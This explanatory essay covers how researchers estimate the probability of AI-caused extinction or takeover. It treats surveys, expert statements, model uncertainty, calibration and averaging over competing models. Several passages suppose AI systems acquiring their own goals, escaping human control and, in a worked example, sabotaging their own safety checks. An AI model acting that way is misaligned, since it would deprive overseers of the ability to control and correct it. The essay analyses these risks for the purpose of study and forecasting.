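# Averaging over a wide range: how researchers estimate existential risk from AI under model uncertainty

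## What a probability of AI catastrophe means, and how far the estimates spread

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the probability that AI will destroy humanity or permanently strip it of control over its future. Researchers and executives have shared estimates of this risk for years under the informal name P(doom), short for "probability of doom", and their estimates range from zero to 99.99%. Because such a catastrophe has never happened and might leave no survivors, no one can check the estimates against a track record.

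The numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend (alignment), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In his full statement, which Axios reprinted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His worry was about future systems; he rated the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

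A day later the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, about the figure. He said 10% was "not unreasonable", but "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as the economist Tim Harford quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). According to *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Hinton also thought that a figure as low as 1% would be silly, and said the danger, which he once placed 30 to 50 years away, might now be ten years away or less.

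Endorsing a number while denying that anyone can estimate it may be a contradiction, depending on what the number stands for.

### Belief, bets and odds

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but AI systems permanently hold all the power would count. Hubinger's figure was only for everyone dying, so his credence in an existential catastrophe must be at least that high.

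A probability of AI catastrophe is usually read as a credence, which is a person's degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but extinction from AI can happen at most once, so there are no past cases to count. In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to measure credence. If a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, a person's credence in rain is given by the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Someone whose price is 10p has a credence of 10%.

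Such prices have to be consistent. A person who pays 60p for a ticket on rain and 50p for a ticket on no rain has spent £1.10 and will get £1 back whether or not it rains. To avoid a certain loss, the two prices must add up to £1. But someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both follow this rule, so the betting test measures what a person believes, not whether they have good reason to believe it.

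An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Instead, the doubter pays the worrier £1 today, and the worrier pays back a larger sum R at the deadline if humanity has survived. Leaving interest aside, a worrier with credence p in extinction breaks even at R = 1/(1 − p), which is £2 at 50%, £1.11 at 10% and £1.01 at 1%. Over a ten-year bet, the difference between the 10% and 1% figures is about one percentage point of interest a year, which ordinary differences in people's borrowing rates would obscure. So betting gives a credence a clear meaning, but it is a poor way to measure credences between 1% and 10%, where much of the public argument takes place.

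Waiting to see who was right does not help either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held pundits accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Harford points out that this tactic is of limited use when the forecast is that all humans will die.

Credences are often easier to compare as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Near 0% and 100%, a small difference in percentage points can be a large difference in odds. The odds fall about a hundredfold between 1% and 0.01%, a difference of less than one percentage point, and rise about a hundredfold between 99% and 99.99%.

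People want these numbers mainly to calculate expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) used expected value to explain why he, a mathematician with no settled view on how worried to be, had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion. The work would actually either prevent extinction and save everyone or make no difference. The expected value weighs a small chance of the first outcome against a large chance of the second.

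Through 2026 Hinton gave a range of 10% to 20%. In October, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had attacked it as unscientific, Hinton told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports the exchange. The car example works equally well at 5% or 20%, so the number doesn't need to be precise. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a similar usage inside the laboratories, where 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Read that way, Hinton's two remarks are compatible, because he can hold a credence and act on it without thinking that he or anyone else has a method for refining it.

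### What AI researchers answered in 2023

Individual statements come from people whom journalists chose to quote. The usual source for a broader sample is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the year before. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the study in 2025. Each participant asked about extinction saw one of three versions of the question, all concerning "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

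| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Answers to the first, general version of the question ranged from 0% to 100%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the middle 90% of answers lay between 0% and 70%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of high answers pulls it up.

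The 14.4% often quoted as the average P(doom) of AI researchers is the mean for the last row of the table. It does not belong beside the 0% to 70% spread, which describes the general question, because it comes from a different, smaller group who were judging only the next 100 years. The time limit seems to have made little difference. The two means are 1.8 points apart, about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could have produced the gap. That would make sense if most respondents expected the danger to arrive this century, which would fit the survey's aggregate forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

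The middle row is more troubling. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe of that kind cannot be more probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave higher answers, with a mean 3.2 points higher and a median twice as high. The difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. No researcher contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions, but naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome more believable.

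The format of the question also affected the answers. In another part of the survey, Grace and colleagues told participants to assume that human-level AI would exist and to divide 100% among possible outcomes for humanity. Participants assigned a mean of 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", well below every mean in the table, although the median was again 5%. Grace and colleagues count such framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also note that only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, and that the participants are experts in AI who are not known to be skilled at forecasting. Superforecasters, generalists whom tournament organisers pick for their accuracy on earlier questions, give estimates of this risk that differ from those of subject experts by roughly a factor of ten.

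Who is surveyed can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the general version to an audience at Harvard University. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, which probably explains much of the gap. But the organisers had also added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development to the wording and offered ranges to tick, and AI had progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the surveys.

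### How much of the spread is disagreement

Published figures differ partly because people were estimating different things. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" can mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers a wider range of outcomes than Hubinger had in mind.

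Even one person's estimates can vary widely with the question, as Paul Christiano's do. In 2023 Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave a 22% probability of an AI takeover. He gave a 20% probability that most humans would die, from any cause, within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. His estimates also depended on assumptions about human effort: he gave 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans had built, and about 50% for the same event if nobody tried to prevent it. A journalist could have accurately reported his P(doom) as either 15% or 50%. He asked readers to treat all of these numbers as rough guesses that changed from day to day. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote in a statement quoted by Axios that if people build superintelligence without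 more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. He gave no percentage, and the warning depends on alignment not improving first.

Time limits are harder to convert than definitions because the conversion depends on when the danger comes. If the risk were a constant 10% per decade, the chance of catastrophe over a century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If nearly all of the danger lay in the few years when AI first overtakes people, 10% for the decade might be close to 10% for all time. The 14.4% that researchers gave for 100 years is about 1.5% per decade if the risk is constant, far below Hubinger's figure, but the two estimates are close if the danger is concentrated in those few years.

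Even so, much of the spread remains. The 1,321 researchers who answered the general question all read the same wording, which set no time limit. Some may have interpreted "severe disempowerment" more loosely than others, but that could hardly explain the difference between 0% and 70%. Publicly stated estimates are as far apart. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, regards every such figure as a wild guess and thinks the outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner lists both, along with Elon Musk at around 20%. These people disagree about how AI will develop and how hard it will be to control.

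Estimates that agree more closely are not necessarily better evidence. When Kauk put the survey's general question to 241 AI language models, the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Much of their agreement probably comes from these shared sources. The same concern applies, less severely, to people who read one another's estimates before giving their own.

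Researchers have given five answers to the question of what to report when estimates vary this much. Some report the mean across all the possibilities they take seriously, which is 16.2% for the survey's general question. Others prefer a summary less affected by high estimates, such as the median of 5%, or publish the whole distribution. A third group gives a range without picking a number inside it, much as Hinton did when he said, in an interview covered by Fortune, that the probability of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. Some critics would give no number, at least where governments might act on it. Still others, including Yampolskiy, think the arguments are strong enough to support a confident figure near one end of the scale.

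## Model uncertainty and calibration

A stated probability of AI catastrophe can be wrong in two ways. The argument behind it may be unsound, and doubt about that is called model uncertainty. Or the person stating it may be poorly calibrated, meaning bad at turning beliefs into numbers, so that, for example, events they call 90% likely happen only 60% of the time. A single remedy, usually a wider range, may not fix both problems, though people can easily assume it will because both are called "uncertainty".

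### When the argument may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked what a reader should believe when a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and the chance that the scientists made a mistake may be far larger than one in a billion.

Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X given that A is true, and the report provides nothing more than that. The probability that the reader wants is

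P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, so the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

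The chance that the report is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Retraction rates also leave out the errors that nobody notices. Physics may have a lower error rate than biomedicine, but it is very unlikely to be a million times lower.

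The formula lowers very high estimates in the same way. Suppose an argument implies a 95% risk of AI catastrophe and has a 70% chance of being sound, and the risk is 10% if the argument is unsound. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 69.5%. With the same 70% and 10% figures, an argument that AI is safe, with an implied risk of 1%, gives an overall risk of 3.7%.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk if it fails | Overall risk, given a 70% chance that it is sound |
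|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 69.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 81.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 15.7% |

Raising the risk in the second column from 10% to 50% adds 12 percentage points to both results. A pessimist would hardly act differently at 81.5% than at 69.5%, but the optimist's estimate more than quadruples. A good estimate of P(X|not A) is therefore more important for someone who relies on a single argument for safety than for someone who relies on a single argument for doom.

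The value of P(X|not A) can't come from the argument itself, because the term covers the cases in which the argument has failed. It might come from a rival argument, the history of other technologies or the views of other informed people, and this choice is a main point of dispute between people who hold confident estimates. The failure of an argument for doom doesn't establish safety, since its conclusion may be true for some other reason. Without an estimate of P(X|not A), the formula gives only a range as wide as P(not A): 66.5% to 96.5% for the pessimistic argument, and 0.7% to 30.7% for the optimistic one.

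### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three conditions. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model that applies the theory to the case must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for many problems but not for the orbits of electrons. If calculation errors are equally likely whatever the theory and model, the probability that the argument is sound is P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C). If each of these three probabilities is 90%, the argument has only a 73% chance of being sound.

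History has examples of all three failures. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was at fault, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the planet. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the physics but left the decay of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to an error of calculation, when one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

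Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of a model's inputs, while model uncertainty concerns whether the model's structure is right. A forecaster predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth may be unsure of its mass and speed, which are parameters, or of whether the model can ignore the pull of the other planets. Risk analysts commonly use only these two categories. Ord and colleagues found that too crude because it leaves out mistakes in the arithmetic and failures of the background theory.

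More data improves estimates of a model's parameters but may not correct a flawed model. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), collecting more data can usually reduce the error that comes from a limited sample, but a straight line fitted to a curved relationship stays wrong however many points there are. *A critical review of statistical calibration/prediction models* (2016), which covers methods in the physical sciences, adds that when a model is inadequate, the uncertainty in its parameters is often a small part of the total uncertainty.

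Structural choices matter most for extreme probabilities. *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, a post by the statisticians behind The Economist's forecast of the 2020 US presidential election, gives an example. The model's central estimate of Joe Biden's share of the vote was about three standard deviations above a tie. If errors follow a normal distribution, that gives Biden a 99.9% chance of winning the popular vote. Switching to a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, lowers this to 98% and raises his chance of losing from about 0.1% to 2%. The forecasters had chosen the normal distribution mainly because it was simpler and the choice had seemed to make little difference.

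A forecaster can break an AI takeover into steps and give each step a range of probabilities. These ranges express parameter uncertainty, but they don't cover uncertainty about whether the steps are the right ones or whether a catastrophe could happen in some other way.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN was then preparing to switch on. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would consume the Earth.

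An older American accelerator, the RHIC, had raised a similar worry about strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists had used an argument with about 30 steps to put that risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

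The safety case for the RHIC particle accelerator contained a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. But nobody could have observed otherwise, since a planet destroyed by such a collision would have no one left to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

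A disaster at the new collider would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Then P(X|not A) × P(not A) must be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. Ord and colleagues assumed that the safety report had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, which they considered generous. Even then, the probability of disaster if the report were flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative. They concluded that the safety report should not settle the question, but did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

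They also praised the report's design, which used three arguments, each needed only if the earlier ones failed. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and then the Earth would have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make. If some were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The collider later ran without disaster, but people would have expected that whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

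The method also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the paper's reasoning is wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. Averaging the two still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point about everyday reasoning in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence level inside the argument. Outside the argument, the reader's confidence should be much lower, because programmers introduce bugs and staff mix up candidates more often than once in a billion times.

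A flaw in the model could in principle mean that the true figure is even higher. Alexander answers that the model's output moved the reader away from 50%, so if the model is worthless, the reader goes back to 50%. This treats the reader's starting belief, or prior, as P(X|not A). The choice of fallback affects the result even here. Alexander notes that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time. A reader who trusts the model 90% would put the chance of defeat at 5% if the fallback chance of winning is 50%, and at 1% if it is 90%.

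Allowing for model error does not always raise a small probability estimate. If a lottery with a billion players is fair, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. The possibility that someone rigged the draw doesn't raise that estimate, because there is no reason to think they rigged it for Bob. Similarly, Ord and colleagues note that dropping a pencil might destroy the world through some unknown mechanism, but not dropping it might do so too.

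Some of Alexander's examples were real. In an online debate about the collider, one person had used the cosmic-ray argument to put the risk at one in 10²⁵. Someone who is 99% sure that this argument is sound can let it reduce their estimate by a factor of at most a hundred. A creationist had calculated odds of 10 to the power of 4,478,296 against a living cell assembling by chance. The arithmetic may well have been right, but it was based on an account of how cells arise that no biologist accepts.

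A commenter on Alexander's post raised a fair objection. The theory that led physicists to consider microscopic black holes also implies that they evaporate. If the theory is nonsense, such black holes most likely don't exist, and the risk goes down. The formula can still be right, but two people who accept it can disagree about the collider's risk because they assign different values to P(X|not A).

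### What calibration is

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, those they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single estimate of 10% can't be described as calibrated or uncalibrated.

The usual way to score a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating their real beliefs.

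As Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out, the score divides into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures calibration, and despite the name, lower values are better. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, which is the event's overall frequency. It is high when a forecaster can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate b multiplied by 1 − b, and the forecaster has no influence on it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this three-part decomposition to every strictly proper score.

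In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, which gives a reliability of zero. Their resolution is also zero, because their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Their Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

Siegert's worked example, which applies easily to the town, has six equally common kinds of day, with chances of rain of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. A second forecaster recognises each kind and states the right chance, except on the wettest days, when they say 100%. Their resolution is 0.029 and their reliability is 0.034, for a score of about 0.215, slightly worse than the colleague who says 30% every day. Their overconfidence on one day in six outweighs the benefit of telling the days apart. If they had said 55% on those days, they would have scored 0.181. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance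 decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) shows that perfect forecasts have to vary as much as the outcomes do, so a forecaster who is cautious every day can't get a perfect score either.

These methods fail for extinction. A forecaster who has always put the chance that humanity will die out this year at 0% has a perfect Brier score so far. Rejecting a 10% risk estimate as too high at the 5% significance level would take about 29 comparable cases without a catastrophe, and there is only one case. If humanity survives, the outcome will favour a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 10% by odds of only 1.1 to 1.

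### How the two problems combine

Both wide and narrow model uncertainty can occur with either good or bad calibration. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, checked political scientists' standard model of US congressional elections against 10,778 district results. About one result should have fallen outside the model's 99.99% ranges, but 61 did. For the vote in the median House seat, the 95% ranges should have missed the result in one or two of 27 elections, but they missed it in 20. Researchers who relied on this model alone had narrow model uncertainty and bad calibration. Ebanks and colleagues then built a model in which national events move all districts together and big local surprises are more common. Only one result fell outside the new model's 99.99% ranges. Someone who relies on this model alone also has narrow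 model uncertainty, but good calibration.

In the wide cases, a forecaster might answer 100 unrelated questions, each time torn equally between a model that implies 10% and a model that implies 50%, and so state the mean, 30%. If about 30 of the events happen, she is well calibrated, although she may never find out which model was right on any question. If only 12 happen, she is badly calibrated because, although she took both models seriously, she gave the higher estimates too much weight.

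This works only if the questions are unrelated. If all 100 had depended on the same choice of model, either about 10 or about 50 of the events would have happened, and 30% would have looked wrong in either case. Estimates of AI risk for 2030, 2050 and 2100 also rest on the same few disputed assumptions, so together they are closer to one test than to three.

Widening a range does not make a forecaster calibrated. Someone who estimates a 10% risk, then adds that it could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, has admitted more doubt, but a scorer would still use the 10%. If the extra possibilities do change that estimate, they may move it in the wrong direction. When Kauk had language models reason at maximum effort instead of medium, the upper ends of their 90% ranges rose by 2.7 percentage points and their best estimates barely moved. The wider ranges are not evidence of accuracy, because there is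 no outcome to compare them with.

Where outcomes do exist, the right amount of widening depends on what was wrong with the model. Ebanks and colleagues' ranges were about 1.4 times as wide as the old ones for single districts and about five times as wide for national results, so no single multiplier would have corrected both. *The parameters uncertainty inflation fallacy* (2016) describes the same problem in the physical sciences, where researchers sometimes widen the uncertainty of a faulty model's parameters until it covers the model's known errors. The widened ranges may then fit the quantity the researchers checked, but they are not guaranteed to fit any other.

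That also limits what a good record on elections can show about AI takeover. Such a record is evidence that a forecaster weighs information sensibly and doesn't overclaim, which is a reason to listen to them. But it doesn't support the theories behind a takeover estimate, such as how training shapes an AI system's goals, because election results don't test those theories. Even a good record on AI benchmark scores would test only a small part of the argument. Finding the faults in the standard election model took thousands of results, and there are no results for AI takeover.

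Researchers have to estimate P(A), the chance that an argument is sound, and the best guide is how often similar arguments have failed. In *The odds of that are something like two to the power*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls telling a man that the odds against humans and chimpanzees sharing their DNA by coincidence were about 2 to the power of 750 million to one. Yudkowsky was right about evolution, but later saw that people who calculate odds like that must be wrong far more often than the odds imply. That judgment about calibration gives a value for model uncertainty. The comparison is harder to make for arguments about AI takeover, because hardly any similar arguments have been settled.

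Forecasters can improve their calibration by answering many questions that resolve soon, checking their scores and correcting their habits. Touzet and colleagues recommend this kind of training for experts who estimate AI risks. If someone's 90% predictions come true 60% of the time, others can also adjust that person's numbers. Neither training nor adjustment will reveal a missing step in an argument about AI.

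To check a risk estimate, Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, setting a team that tries to demonstrate the danger against one that tries to assess it objectively, and looking for independent arguments. If two arguments share no assumptions and each has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 9%. A risk model may also imply a certain number of smaller accidents, which researchers can compare with the number that occur. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) describes a further check from structural engineering. Engineers fit the same model separately to several experiments and compare what each version predicts for the quantity they cannot measure. If the predictions differ widely, the engineers know before any structure collapses that the choice between versions matters.

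## The case for averaging over the whole range

Someone can be partly convinced both by the argument that AI will take over and by the argument that it will stay manageable. Researchers who favour averaging think this person doesn't have to pick a side, and should instead weight each model by how credible they find it, multiply each weight by the risk that the model implies, and report the sum. Defenders of this method argue that the laws of probability require this answer once someone has settled on the weights and the risks, so it isn't just a compromise between the two views.

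### Deriving the mean

Suppose exactly one of the models M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ is right. The weight wᵢ is the person's credence in model Mᵢ, so the weights add up to 1, and pᵢ is the probability of the catastrophe X if Mᵢ is right. The catastrophe can happen with M₁ being right, or with M₂ being right, and so on, and these cases don't overlap. So

P(X) = P(X and M₁) + P(X and M₂) + … + P(X and Mₙ).

The probability that Mᵢ is right and the catastrophe also happens is wᵢ × pᵢ, which gives

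P(X) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

This is the law of total probability, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied to the collider with two models, "the argument is sound" and "the argument is unsound".

Some people would rather spread their belief over every value of p from 0 to 1 than over a short list of models. A density f(p), whose total area is 1, then replaces the weights, and an integral replaces the sum:

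P(X) = ∫₀¹ p f(p) dp.

This is the mean of the distribution. If f is flat between 1% and 99%, the mean is 50%. If it is flat on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 1% to 2% gets as much weight as the range from 20% to 40%, the mean is 21%. A person who says only "somewhere between 1% and 99%" hasn't said enough to determine their mean.

A researcher might be undecided between three models. In the pessimistic model, training gives advanced AI systems goals of their own, and nobody can control these systems. In the middle model, the danger is real but comes with enough warning that people usually deal with it. In the optimistic model, AI remains a tool.

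| Model | Weight | Risk if the model is right | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 10% | 90% | 9.0 points |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 5.0 points |
| Optimistic | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04 points |
| All three | 100% | | 14.0% |

The pessimistic model has a tenth of the weight and contributes 64% of the mean. If the researcher ruled it out, the other two weights would scale up to 56% and 44%, and the mean would fall to 5.6%. The exact risk under the optimistic model hardly affects the mean. Cutting that risk from 0.1% to one in a million would lower the mean by only 0.04 points. Moving one percentage point of weight from the other two models to the pessimistic one would raise it by about 0.84 points. Two people who both average over models will therefore argue mostly about how much weight to give the most pessimistic model they find believable.

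The same arithmetic makes extreme estimates hard to hold, because they require being nearly sure that a rival model is wrong. The mean can't be smaller than any one model's contribution, so someone whose overall estimate is below 1% must give the pessimistic model a weight of less than about 1.1%. Someone whose estimate is above 99% can give the optimistic model at most about 1%.

If the researcher could learn which model is right, there is a 90% chance that her estimate would fall, to 10% or to 0.1%. She should still say 14% today, because the one-in-ten chance of a jump to 90% balances the likely fall. So it is coherent to expect that clearer thinking would show the risk to be small, and still to worry about it while nobody knows which model is right.

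### Why a single event needs only the mean

A distribution over probabilities contains more information than a single number, but no bet on an event that can happen only once can make use of the extra information. Imagine a contract that pays £a if the catastrophe happens and £b if it doesn't, and assume the money can be collected either way. Under a model with risk p, the contract is worth ap + b(1 − p). The average of this over all the models is a × E[p] + b × (1 − E[p]), where E[p] is the mean risk. Since the contract's value is a straight-line function of p, the spread of the distribution doesn't affect the average. Two people with the same mean should therefore pay the same price, even if only one of them is confident in her model.

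Averaging also gives a forecaster the best expected score. A forecaster who states a probability q expects a Brier score of E[p](1 − q)² + (1 − E[p])q², which is lowest when q equals E[p]. The researcher with three models would therefore expect her best score from stating 14.0%, although none of her models implies that figure. The same holds for every proper score, because for any given q the expected score is a linear function of p.

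In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage considered people who feel unsure of their probabilities and might want to attach second-order probabilities to them. He argued that the two would combine into one composite probability, the expected value. Someone unsure of the second-order probabilities would need a third order, and so on indefinitely. Suppose the researcher can't decide whether the pessimistic model deserves a weight of 5% or 15%. If she finds the two equally plausible and scales the other weights to fit, the mean is again 14.0%.

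De Finetti disliked the idea of an "unknown probability" because he thought a credence belongs to the person who holds it and has no true value for that person to be wrong about. But people can be unsure about facts, such as whether training gives AI systems goals of their own, and p can stand for what they would believe if they knew those facts. Philosophers went on disputing whether beliefs about one's own beliefs make sense. Brian Skyrms defended them in 1980, and later that decade Henry Kyburg argued that an ordinary joint distribution over events and hypotheses could always replace them. On either view, the probability of a single event is the mean of p.

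### Two coins and a button

The best-known illustration comes from a 2022 forum exchange about an essay that had used a different average. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who then worked at the FTX Foundation, a funder of research on AI risk, described two coin flips. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, the second coin is one that lands heads 99% of the time; if it lands tails, the second coin is one that lands heads only 1% of the time. The probability that the second flip is heads is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 1%, or 50%.

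The geometric mean of the two probabilities of heads, which is the square root of their product, is just under 10%, and the same calculation for tails also gives just under 10%. Someone who used these figures to price two tickets, one paying £1 on heads and the other £1 on tails, would sell the pair for about 20p and be certain to lose money, because one of the tickets must pay out £1.

The geometric mean of odds, which the essay had used, also gives 50% in this case and so passes the test. It differs from the arithmetic mean in Rheingans-Yoo's second case. A person thinks the chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, and considers the two equally likely. Pressing a button gains them $80 if they win the bet and loses them $20 if they don't. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which gives a press an expected value of 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, at which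 a press would have an expected loss of about $11.

Repeating the bet many times shows which figure is right. If 1,000 people each press their own button, half with a 1% chance of winning and half with a 49% chance, and none of them know which they have, about 5 people in the first group and 245 in the second will win, or 250 in all. Together they will collect $20,000 and pay $15,000, for an average gain of $5 each. If they had relied on the 9% figure, none of them would have pressed.

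Rheingans-Yoo argued for the arithmetic mean only when a person has a distribution that represents their own beliefs and has to act on it. He thought a geometric mean might well be better for the earlier step of combining forecasts from different experts.

### When the spread matters

He also set aside the option of learning more before choosing. Someone who could learn whether the chance was 49% or 1% would press the button only at 49%, since a press is worth $29 at 49% and loses $19 at 1%. This is worth $14.50 on average, compared with $5 for pressing without knowing, so the information is worth up to $9.50. Nobody could work that out from the 25% figure alone, because someone certain that the chance was 25% would gain nothing from learning more.

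New evidence also changes the mean, by an amount that depends on the models behind it. Suppose engineers run a test that might catch an AI system sabotaging its own safety checks. The researcher thinks the test has a 60% chance of catching this if the pessimistic model is right, 20% if the middle one is right and 5% if the optimistic one is. After a positive result, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the pessimistic model from 10% to 33% and the mean from 14.0% to 35.6%. A negative result lowers the mean to 9.3%. She could not have calculated either new mean from the 14% alone.

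The blogger titotal makes this point with a coin of unknown bias. A person who starts with a flat distribution over the possible biases and then sees three heads in a row should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 80%, which is the right number to bet with. But a person who keeps only the 80%, and not the distribution, will not know how to update it after the fourth flip.

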